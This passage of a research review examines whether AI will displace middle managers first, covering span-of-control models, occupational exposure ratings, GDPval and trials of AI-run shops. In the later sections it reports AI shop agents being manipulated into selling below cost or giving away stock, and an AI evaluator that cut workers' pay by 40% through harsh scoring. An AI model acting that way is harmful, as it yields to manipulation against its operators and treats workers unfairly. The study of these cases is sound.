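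Nobody has measured f, and Farach states that the paper's values are assumptions, with c0 starting at 0.3 and f set to 0.06 or 0.12. Data on firms that became flatter after adopting AI can't reveal f either, because spans would widen at first whether or not they eventually reached a ceiling. The closest evidence Farach offers is a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, who tested AI models on choices in software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available and 21.0% of the time when finding it would take substantial further work. That fits the idea of a residue of work that AI handles badly. But training raised one model's accuracy by 17.9 percentage points, so the residue may be shrinking, and choices in a software project are quite different from managing people.

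The formula also assumes that managers spend all their time on individual subordinates. But an operations manager has to prepare a budget however many people report to them. If such duties take 30% of the week, every span in the table falls by 30%, so the ceiling drops from 20 to 14. Such duties can't create a ceiling by themselves, because the span would still grow without limit if f were zero.

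Whether wider spans eliminate managers' jobs depends on whether the firm can sell more. The table holds the number of workers at 1,000, whereas Farach's simulation holds the number of managers at 20, with 400 people available to hire. At the start those managers can supervise only 67 workers, but as AI improves they can supervise more, up to a limit of 333 if f is 0.06. The same formula therefore describes both a firm that dismisses half its managers and one that keeps them all and hires hundreds of workers.

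### Who checks the AI's work

Spans of control only widen in Farach's model. Xu and colleagues, in a paper revised in March 2026, find that they can narrow first. This is because they assume that a person checks everything generative AI produces, since it makes confident mistakes. Who does the checking depends on where the firm uses the AI.

Clerks who use AI to draft answers to claims they couldn't have settled alone don't know enough to judge the drafts, so the manager has to check them. Checking a draft takes less time than answering from scratch, so the effect resembles that of faster communication, and the firm likewise hires clerks who know less. In the insurance office, the span was 8 when each hard claim took half a manager's day. If AI cuts this to a third of a day, the span narrows to 6. It then widens to 6.4 at a quarter of a day and almost 12 at a tenth.

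The checking time works like Farach's f. However good the AI's drafts become, the manager still has to check the draft for each hard claim and correct those that turn out wrong. If this takes an average of 0.15 of a day per hard claim, the span can't rise above 8.6 as long as the manager checks every draft, so the office's span would end up about where it began.

If AI settles the easy claims itself, clerks check its decisions. The firm then needs fewer clerks, but the hard claims still reach the managers, so there are fewer clerks per manager. Firms also want clerks who know more, because a clerk must be able to settle a claim to check it. These clerks ask managers fewer questions, which eventually reduces the need for managers sharply.

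Xu and colleagues give illustrative values for pay, checking time and correction time. With these values and an error rate of 25%, the firm needs 20% fewer clerks and 17% fewer managers when AI takes on half of all claims. When AI takes on 80%, the firm needs 32% fewer clerks and 66% fewer managers.

In the third arrangement they model in detail, AI answers the clerks' questions and the manager checks its answers. The span drops abruptly when the firm adopts the system, because the firm switches to less skilled clerks, and then widens as the AI covers more questions.

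The early narrowing of spans is less general than Xu and colleagues describe. In their equations, when AI helps clerks with hard claims, spans narrow at first only if clerks could already settle more than half of all claims alone. When AI settles claims itself, spans narrow at first only if clerks could settle fewer than half. Otherwise, spans widen from the start.

The results also assume that a person checks everything. Firms that check one draft in ten would have much wider spans of control, but more mistakes would reach customers. Competition may push firms to check less, as Catalini and colleagues expect. Xu and colleagues assume that the AI's error rate doesn't depend on its ability, although they report that their main results hold if better AI makes fewer errors. Their model firm has two layers, and the senior expert represents middle management, though an expert who answers clerks'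 questions is closer to a first-line supervisor.

### Which layer goes first

The models so far give little indication of which managers a firm would replace. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, compare the cost of a person and an AI at each level of a hierarchy. A firm gives a task to whichever is cheaper, after adding the expected cost of errors, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. In their model, pay rises by a constant multiple from each level to the next, so on cost alone the head of the firm is the most attractive person to replace.

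Banerjee and colleagues get a peak in the middle by multiplying the cost incentive at each level by a feasibility factor, which is lowest near the top because senior people are accountable for big decisions. The product is an index of vulnerability. The example below uses invented numbers to calculate the index for the firm with 144 managers, assuming that pay doubles at each level and that the cost incentive is proportional to pay.

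| Level | Cost incentive | Feasibility, case A | Index, case A | Feasibility, case B | Index, case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of the firm | 16 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 2 managers | 8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 16 managers | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 125 supervisors | 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 workers | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In case A the 16 middle managers are the most vulnerable, and in case B the workers are. Pay is the same in both cases, so the order depends only on the feasibility numbers.

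For a peak in the middle, feasibility must at first rise faster than the cost incentive falls as one moves down from the top, and from some level on it must rise more slowly. Banerjee and colleagues assume this condition rather than derive it from their cost equations. Even when it holds, the peak may fall on the first-line supervisors, because Banerjee and colleagues count the lowest layer of management as an intermediate level. In case A this would happen if the feasibility for the 16 managers were 0.3 instead of 0.5.

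Their result on delayering has a similar weakness. They show that AI can make the cheapest hierarchy shallower, but they assume that a firm with more layers than it would need without AI can always remove one without raising its costs. That assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Pay in their formula also rises very steeply with each layer. Adding one layer to the firm in the table would raise the cost of its head from 16 times a worker's to about 58 times.

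The model leaves out what managers do all day, so it can't show whether the remaining people would cope without them. Its formula for the cost of AI adds a running cost to a training cost spread over many users. That fits software, but the formula has no separate term for robots, which a firm must buy again for each workplace. The index is therefore a better guide to office hierarchies than to warehouses. Even in an office, a firm would need feasibility figures for each level to use the index, and Banerjee and colleagues provide none.

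## Ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI

Exposure ratings are the closest available substitute for the feasibility figures missing from Banerjee and colleagues' index. They cover hundreds of occupations, and most managers score higher than cleaners and drivers, which is consistent with the claim that managers will be displaced first. But office clerks and call-centre staff score higher than managers.

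### How researchers build a score

Most ratings start from an official list of the tasks in each occupation. The American list is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that links 923 occupations to about 18,800 tasks. Researchers rate each task, often by whether AI could halve the time it takes without lowering quality, then average the ratings for each occupation.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, used seven AI models to rate tasks and published the instructions. These describe a worker of average skill with a laptop and a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web, write documents and manage a calendar, but has no sensors, robot arms or custom link to the company's databases. A task scores 1 if this agent alone could halve the time it takes, and 0.5 if that would require extra software or the ability to interpret images. It scores 0 if even those additions would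 not be enough, or if more than half of the work is physical or depends on meeting people face to face.

The table applies these rules to two jobs in the example warehouse, with invented time shares and ratings.

| Job | Task | Share of time | Rating | Share × rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations manager | Write reports and emails | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| | Plan next month's staffing | 15% | 1 | 0.15 |
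| | Track orders in the company's systems | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| | Meet shift leads and settle disputes | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| | Inspect the site | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| | **Score** | | | **0.45** |
| Picker | Walk and collect goods | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| | Pack and load | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| | Check labels against the order | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| | Report damaged stock | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| | **Score** | | | **0.05** |

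The 0.5 is a judgment about how much to count tasks that need software nobody has built yet, and no data can settle it. If such tasks scored 0, the manager would get 0.35 and the picker 0. If they scored 1, the manager would get 0.55 and the picker 0.10. The manager scores higher either way, but national totals change greatly. In one version of Mouchel and colleagues' index, the number of Americans in occupations that score above 0.5 rises from 8.6 million to 45 million as this value goes from 0 to 1.

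The time shares affect the picker's score more than the manager's. If every task counted equally, the manager's score would rise only to 0.50, but the picker's would rise from 0.05 to 0.25, because reporting damaged stock would count as much as walking and lifting.

Neither list includes choosing the picker's next shelf, because the scanner already does that. Ratings cover the work people still do, so a job can score low because software already does its most exposed tasks.

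### Why the order reversed after 2013

The best-known early rating, *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, put many manual jobs at high risk of computerisation and managers at low risk. Technology experts judged a sample of occupations, and a machine-learning algorithm extended their judgements to the rest of the American job market. The rating covered every kind of computerisation, including mobile robots, over perhaps a decade or two.

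Frey and Osborne thought machines would struggle with three kinds of work: handling objects in awkward or cluttered places, being original, and dealing with people. They rated managers as low risk because managers do a great deal of negotiating and persuading. They rated much driving, warehouse and production work as high risk because it seemed to need little of any of the three. They also rated office support staff as high risk, and these jobs have stayed near the top in later ratings.

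Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors asked a narrower question in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), namely which tasks a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do in half the time, either alone or with extra software. They introduced the scale of 1, 0.5 and 0, and other researchers still use their ratings. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues averaged those ratings by broad occupational group, giving each occupation equal weight. Construction scored lowest, at 0.069, and computer and mathematical jobs highest, at 0.741.

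The order reversed largely because the studies asked different questions. Eloundou and her co-authors asked about language models, which can draft a manager's report but can't carry a box, and did not ask about machines that do physical work. Progress in AI also explains some of the change. Frey and Osborne treated originality as a barrier to automation, but language models have since become good at writing and design.

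### Managers, supervisors and workers on one scale

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, rates middle managers, manual workers and service workers on one scale. For *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland. Each person rated tasks from their own broad field on a scale from 0 (no potential for automation by generative AI) to 100 (full potential). Experts reviewed a large sample of the 2,861 tasks, and their review noticeably lowered the scores for manual work. The researchers then used AI models to reconcile the two sets of scores and to predict scores for the tasks in the international classification of occupations.

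Each occupation's score is the plain average of its task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread in the table below is the standard deviation, which is large when an occupation mixes tasks that AI could do with tasks it couldn't.

| Group | Occupation | Score | Spread | ILO category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call-centre staff | Contact centre salespersons | 0.61 | 0.10 | Exposed, gradient 4 (highest) |
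| | Contact centre information clerks | 0.58 | 0.06 | Exposed, gradient 3 |
| Office clerks | General office clerks | 0.60 | 0.10 | Exposed, gradient 4 |
| Managers | Business services and administration managers | 0.42 | 0.10 | Exposed, gradient 2 |
| | Supply and distribution managers | 0.38 | 0.05 | Minimal exposure |
| First-line supervisors | Office supervisors | 0.43 | 0.11 | Exposed, gradient 2 |
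| | Manufacturing supervisors | 0.35 | 0.13 | Minimal exposure |
| Drivers | Car, taxi and van drivers | 0.28 | 0.23 | Exposed, gradient 1 |
| | Heavy truck and lorry drivers | 0.24 | 0.22 | Minimal exposure |
| Warehouse workers | Hand packers | 0.20 | 0.05 | Not exposed |
| | Freight handlers | 0.14 | 0.03 | Not exposed |
| Cleaners | Cleaners in offices and hotels | 0.12 | 0.02 | Not exposed |

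Managers score roughly halfway between cleaners and office clerks. The classification doesn't separate middle managers from other managers, and chief executives also score 0.38, so these figures can't show which rank of management is most exposed.

The ILO classes taxi drivers as exposed but not supply and distribution managers, even though the managers' average score is ten points higher. An occupation with a low average still counts as exposed if its average plus its spread reaches 0.5. The sum is 0.43 for supply and distribution managers and 0.51 for taxi drivers, presumably because choosing a route or taking payment scores far higher than driving does. As in the warehouse example, the ILO's averages give small tasks as much weight as large ones, because neither the international classification nor the Polish one records how often people do each task.

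The firm version of the sequencing claim compares managers with the people below them, so the most useful comparison is within a workplace.

| Workplace | Workers | Supervisors | Managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building site | Labourers, 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Factory | Labourers, 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Hotel | Cleaners, 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Shop | Sales assistants, 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Office | General clerks, 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

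On building sites and in factories, exposure rises with rank, which fits the claim. In shops, it barely changes with rank, and sales assistants score slightly above their supervisors. In offices, it falls with rank. In hotels, the pattern depends on which workers one compares with the manager, since receptionists score 0.51, well above the manager. If these scores predicted the order of job losses, many clerks, receptionists and call-centre agents would lose their jobs before their managers.

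### How far newer ratings agree

The ratings published in 2026 consistently indicate that language models can do little physical work. In the version of Mouchel and colleagues' index that is not adjusted to match how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, physical tasks average about 0.06, compared with 0.12 in the 2023 ratings. Rated exposure for the lowest-paid fifth of American workers fell from 0.18 to 0.13, while for the highest-paid fifth it stayed at about 0.49.

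The researchers warn that a low score for physical work does not mean the work is safe from change. Their models use news and research to rate each task, and business and technology journalists write far more about AI in offices than on building sites.

The ratings agree much less about office jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) gives zero to every task that fails a test for physical work, which removes about 43% of tasks. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among the tasks that pass, the correlation falls to around 0.4. So most of the agreement comes from separating physical work from everything else, which doesn't help rank a manager against a clerk. Scores for individual occupations can also differ widely between ratings. Court reporters score 0.96 in the 2023 ratings but 0.21 in the version of Mouchel and colleagues'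 index adjusted for Claude use.

Even the agreement between ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that two of the most common measures both draw on O\*NET, so they are not independent. The ILO's scores are a better check because they come from a different list of tasks.

Anthropic measured exposure in March 2026 by what people do with Claude. A task counts only if Eloundou and her co-authors rated it above zero in 2023 and it appears often enough in work-related use. It counts in full if Claude does it automatically and by half if Claude assists a person. Computer programmers came first, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers, at 67%, were also among the most exposed. This supports the ILO's high scores for call-centre staff and clerks. It is much weaker evidence about manual jobs, because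 a task rated zero in 2023 counts as zero here however often people use Claude for it. About 30% of workers, including cooks and dishwashers, had no coverage.

### Who uses AI at work

Senior staff use AI more than the people below them. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) followed more than 30,000 American employees through Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026. The share who used AI frequently rose from under 10% to over 27%. By the first quarter of 2026, it was in the low 40s among senior leaders and the low 20s among individual contributors, who manage nobody. Makridis says use follows the hierarchy, which would put middle managers in between.

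If managers' tasks were easier to hand to AI than cleaners' tasks, we would expect managers to use AI more often than individual contributors. But individual contributors include both programmers and cleaners, so some of the gap in use may reflect the kind of work people do rather than their rank. Frequent use could also mean either that AI has replaced some of a manager's work or that it has only helped the manager do more of it.

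Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Makridis thinks that employees infer the strategy from how their managers behave. If so, managers partly control how quickly their staff adopt AI, much as the middle managers in Pinsonneault and Kraemer's review shaped the effects of earlier computers.

### Testing AI on managers' work

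Exposure ratings are judgements about what AI could do, whereas OpenAI's GDPval test measures how well AI does the work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including general and operations managers and first-line supervisors of shop, office and production workers. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which.

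Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and stronger models have followed. In the original results, the best models came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did poorly.

These scores cover the documents that managers produce. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on communication between people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. They also gave complete instructions for each task. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out what was missing. Working out what needs doing is a large part of an operations manager's job, so a high GDPval score may overstate how much of that job AI can do. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds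 83 longer tasks from 36 more occupations, including purchasing managers, but its results cover only the original 220 tasks.

Someone also has to check the work. The experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If an expert reviews one attempt and does the task from scratch whenever the attempt isn't good enough, then

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × expert's time.

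GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, so the total is about 360 minutes, 11% less than the expert would take alone. If it succeeded 70% of the time, the total would be about 235 minutes, or 42% less, and review would take up nearly half of that total.

GDPval can't directly test whether middle managers will be displaced before manual and service workers are automated. It covers only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital, so it has no scores for cleaners or pickers to compare with the managers' scores.

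### What the ratings leave out

Language-model ratings exclude robots by design. Mouchel and colleagues rate exposure to an imagined AI agent that cannot do physical work, and Gmyrek and colleagues consider only generative AI. If a company sold a robot that could clean any hotel room for a dollar, the cleaner's score of 0.12 would stay the same. The higher scores for managers therefore show that language models can do more of a manager's work than of a cleaner's. Determining whether software will replace managers before robots replace cleaners would require ratings of both technologies with dates attached. Some researchers do rate robots separately, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* cites a European comparison of exposure to AI, software and robots.

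The ratings also miss much of algorithmic management. The software that directs pickers to the next shelf need not be generative AI, and firms were using such software long before ChatGPT. A manufacturing supervisor's rating of 0.35 therefore leaves out some of the software most likely to take over a supervisor's tasks. This makes managers look safer than they are, just as leaving out robots makes cleaners look safer.

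An occupation can also grow after machines take over some of its tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues give the example of bank tellers, whose exposure score is now 0.58. Cash machines took over much of their routine work in the 1990s, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and needed more tellers. But Gmyrek and colleagues also warn that even partial automation can reduce the number of workers a firm needs, and that the remaining tasks may add up to a job nobody wants.

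Firms may also be slow to adopt available AI. Anthropic calculated that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude was covering only 33% of it. Cost, poor internet connections and a lack of digital skills slow adoption. When exposed workers lose their jobs, AI may not be the reason, since Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising months before ChatGPT's release.

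Legal responsibility can keep people in jobs with very high exposure scores. Credit and loans officers score 0.60, in the ILO's top category, but Gmyrek and colleagues think banks may hesitate to let AI approve mortgages because they want a person to be accountable.

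## Experiments with AI in the manager's role

GDPval tested AI on the documents that managers write. Other experiments have tested AI on duties that involve people, such as interviewing applicants or scoring workers. The evidence is strongest for job interviews, where one experiment covered tens of thousands of applicants. It is weakest for running a whole workplace, where the few trials have no human-run workplace for comparison.

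### Hiring

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment with 70,000 job applicants. The partner, the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions, was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). After an initial screen, applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview alongside a standardised test and made the hiring decision.

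Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. In the August 2025 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also reported 18% more job starts and 17% more workers still in the job after 30 days, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts. These are relative gains, so if 100 applicants started work after human interviews, 118 would start from an equally large group interviewed by the AI. Because retention rose about as much as job starts, the extra hires seem to have stayed through the first month about as often as everyone else. They were also no less productive.

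The transcripts suggest this is because the AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' but still responded to what each applicant said, so they yielded more information relevant to hiring. Jabarian and Henkel think AI helps most where many people at a firm do the same questioning, each a little differently. AI would have much less of that variation to remove for an operations manager who hires one shift lead a year.

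eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, which used up some of the time saved, and that about 7% of the AI interviews had technical glitches. Applicants found the AI much less natural, yet nearly four in five of those who had a choice picked it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring software, cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job.

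An AI interview can also change which applicants stay in the hiring process. *Better Together* (2025) advertised four real positions and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes, but only 1,108 finished it. Those who finish may want the job more, which could make an AI interview look better at finding good candidates than it is. Jabarian and Henkel's random assignment avoids much of this problem because applicants in every group faced an interview.

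Fairness is harder to check than offers and job starts. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service, covering about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. Outcomes looked equal overall, but there were disparities by age and salary.

None of these experiments had AI do a middle manager's main work. The AI took over a task from recruiters, who are specialists rather than managers, and the successful applicants went into customer service, which is close to the call-centre work that the ILO rates as more exposed to AI than management.

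### Assigning and coordinating work

Software already chooses the next job for many drivers and warehouse pickers. Coordinating people whose tasks depend on one another is harder. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment by Zohrehvand and colleagues in which an AI manager coordinated human workers through communication alone, and team performance rose. The experiment tested only coordination, a managerial duty that Garicano's theory of managers as problem solvers leaves out.

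The evidence is less clear when the workers are AI agents too. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* calls this evidence contradictory and mentions a study in which teams without a boss beat teams with one on four reasoning tasks.

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 as a manager of human and AI workers in 20 simulated projects, such as an airline launch. It compared a manager that assigned every task at the start according to skills, one that reasoned about its next action at each step, and one that picked actions at random. It ran each project five times.

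In projects with a lot of action to organise, such as marketing campaigns, assigning all the tasks at the start produced a goal-completion score 0.373 higher on average than reasoning step by step. Better results could also take much longer. In one group of projects, the average run took 46.9 hours, compared with 2.7 for the random manager, because later tasks had to wait for human workers to finish earlier ones. Assigning tasks in bulk reduced the waiting.

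That result concerns the part of a manager's job most like drawing up a rota, which firms have used software to do for decades. It doesn't show that the AI could cope if half the workers called in sick on the second day. The projects were also simulated, so nobody bore the consequences of a bad assignment.

### Feedback, evaluation and pay

Firms could save a lot of money by having AI evaluate work and set pay based on the result, if workers put up with it. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) tests whether they do. Participants completed repeated rounds of production. After each round, either a human manager or a working AI system scored them, and the score set their wage.

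The researchers trained the AI on evaluation principles that people defined, but it scored more harshly than the human managers and cut wages by 40% in comparison. Workers' motivation did not fall, however. It depended on how fair they thought the evaluation was, regardless of who did it, and the lower pay did not make the AI seem unfair enough to discourage them.

The experiment covers evaluation and pay in a setup the researchers controlled, and it is a poor guide to how long such an arrangement would last. An ordinary warehouse that paid 40% less than its neighbour would probably lose its pickers, even if they thought the scoring was fair. The harsh scores are also a problem for the employer, because they mean the AI did not simply copy the judgement of the managers it might replace.

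*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a field experiment in which a chatbot coached customer support agents during live conversations. Novices began to work more like the top performers. They became faster and more fluent, and customers' mood improved. The most skilled agents performed slightly worse, possibly because they relied on the chatbot too much.

In Garicano's theory, this should widen spans of control. But the gains don't always go to novices. The same review covers a telemarketing experiment that randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, with or without help from an AI chatbot. The skilled agents benefited most. If that pattern is common, supervisors would still have to coach weaker staff. In both cases, the AI took over part of one duty while people kept serving the customers.

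### Running a whole site

An AI that can do each of a manager's duties separately may still fail at the whole job, so the startup Andon Labs has tried giving AI the full role. In Project Vend, its 2025 trial with Anthropic, a Claude model named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic reported that Claudius was good at finding suppliers and quickly located two sellers of Dutch products when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk. It also lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

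For phase two, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer models, changed the instructions and added tools. Claudius now set prices that left a profit margin, and The Next Web reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius's eagerness to please still made it easy to exploit. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated another vending machine that Andon Labs had set up until it gave away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

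Project Vend tested shopkeeping more than management. An Andon Labs experiment in April 2026 added employees. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. At the shop, Andon Market, software manages and people do the physical work, as the sequencing claim predicts. The table shows who did what, according to The Next Web and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

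| Duty | The AI agent | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Advertised the jobs, interviewed by telephone and offered some applicants work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes | Andon Labs employs the staff and guarantees their pay |
| Scheduling | Lost the rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in | Staff cover the shifts |
| Buying and pricing | Chose the stock and set prices; ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 on sale | Staff restock the shelves and greet customers |
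| Discipline | Wrote the attendance policy, gave warnings, arranged training and recommended a dismissal | Andon Labs prompted the recommendation, reviewed it and carried it out |

The dismissal, in August 2026, drew the most attention. One employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's own policy was that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days should lead to a written warning, and repeated lateness could end in dismissal. But the agent no longer had the policy in its memory. It recommended letting the person go only after Andon Labs told it to search for the policy and consider whether the employee was a good fit.

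Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would have acted much sooner. When the company replayed the situation with other AI models, the most advanced reached the same verdict and weaker ones were more hesitant. (News reports disagree about which Claude model was running the shop: The Star names Opus 4.8, and The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6.)

Sources disagree about how much the agent managed without help. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by the agent itself, reports that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" when it gets stuck. The Next Web counters that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt. Both could be true if the agent handles the many small decisions and people step in for the few large ones, which is the division Farach's model assumes.

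Luna often failed where one of its duties depended on another. Two doctors who visited in June wanted to buy two mugs, but customers pay by talking to Luna on a telephone, and Luna was offline. Nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. Co-founder Axel Backlund told Good Morning America that Luna could do each of the tasks individually, but that some "strategic element" might be missing.

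The shop's finances are poor. Early on, the agent had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, while rent was about $7,500 a month. In September, Slashdot reported in a headline about a visit by SFGate that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. A human manager might also have lost money in the same premises, so this isn't strong evidence against AI managers. Andon Labs never expected a profit, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup.

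Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, hires staff and orders supplies while baristas make the coffee. The café made more than $5,700 in sales between mid-April and early May, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*, 2026). Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Even so, the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities (Fortune, 2026).

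These trials come closest to testing a manager's whole job, but the job is that of a first-line supervisor. The agent in San Francisco had hired only three people by the time of the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires, and none of them managed anyone. Andon Labs acts as the layer of management above the agent. It employs the staff and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. To learn how such agents would affect middle managers, an experimenter would need to measure how much human time each shop takes. A retail chain would need few area managers if one person could oversee 50 shops like this, but if each shop needed someone to recover its policies and approve its dismissals, the chain would replace its shop managers and create more work for its middle managers.

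### Deciding before the evidence is in

Some managerial decisions are hard because the evidence that would settle them doesn't exist yet. A warehouse choosing between two suppliers can decide immediately if one has lost its safety certificate. Otherwise, it may learn which was better only after a winter of deliveries. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Taste-Bench, the benchmark Farach cites, which measures how well AI models make both kinds of choice.

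Pan and colleagues used records of AI agents working on software and AI research tasks. Agents often attempt the same task several times, and two attempts can start the same way and then diverge. If one later succeeds and the other fails, the record shows which direction was better. They also used runs in which an agent gave up on one approach and finished with another. They hid everything in each record after the point of choice and asked a model to pick between the two directions.

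The resulting test had 502 questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from research. Because models often pick whichever option comes first, each question appeared twice with the options in reverse order, and a model scored only if it answered correctly both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

The accuracy figures Farach cites are averages over these 14 models. Accuracy fell from 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record to 21.0%, no better than guessing, when the evidence required substantial later work. Letting models reason for longer didn't help. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 0.2 percentage points and that of a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rose by 2.2.

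This would be good news for human managers if people did better at the same choices, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well people do. Two human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the answers on which they took a clear side, but they had already seen how the attempts turned out. Farach points out that Pan and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers were right before they saw the outcomes. Perhaps nobody could have known the right answers at that point. A hard decision protects a manager's job only if the manager makes it better than software does, or if the firm wants a person to be accountable for it.

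Pan and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on reasoning written by a copy of the model that had been given the right answers. Its score on software questions from tasks that were not in its training data rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. They then gave its choices as advice to an agent working on 41 software tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, compared with 39.0% when all the advice was correct.

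The advice concerned choices that had come up in earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so Farach compares it more to institutional memory than to foresight. Yet long-serving middle managers also contribute by remembering what the firm has already tried. The benchmark tests only one duty, on software and research projects where nobody is responsible for the outcome.

### How managers and workers respond

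Even a capable AI manager needs people willing to introduce it and work under it. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explores the idea of a manager "clone", an AI agent that is trained on a manager's messages and past decisions and attends meetings or makes decisions in the manager's place. In six two-hour workshops, 13 managers and 10 workers invented stories about workplaces with such clones and then discussed them.

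The participants could imagine clones sitting in on meetings, passing information between ranks and taking over routine work. Leavitt and Whisler also expected computers to take over the task of passing information up and down from middle managers. In the imagined workplaces, a clone could take on several duties at once, with a human manager still behind it. But managers worried about becoming replaceable, both managers and workers worried about who would be accountable, and some feared that clones would flatten hierarchies and weaken people's sense of belonging. Because the scenarios were fictional and the group was small, the workshops show what people worry about but not how a clone would affect a team.

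*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom each watched one of three randomly assigned videos. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it could displace workers, and the third was a placebo. The displacement video reduced managers' intentions to adopt and advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a typical manager down to about the 31st to 34th percentile of the placebo group.

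The productivity video had no significant effect on average, although it made managers who knew little about AI more willing to advocate it. Employers may therefore fail to win managers over with productivity figures. The experiment measures intentions shortly after a video, in a setting where human managers make all the decisions, and doesn't test AI in any managerial duty. A manager whose boss has already bought the software may also have no say.

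The displacement video also lowered the managers' staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, so they planned less hiring as well as less use of AI. Middle managers who act on such fears could slow the adoption of software that threatens their jobs, as some did with earlier computers in Pinsonneault and Kraemer's review, and also leave fewer openings for the workers below them.

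## Algorithmic management in ride-hailing, delivery and warehouses

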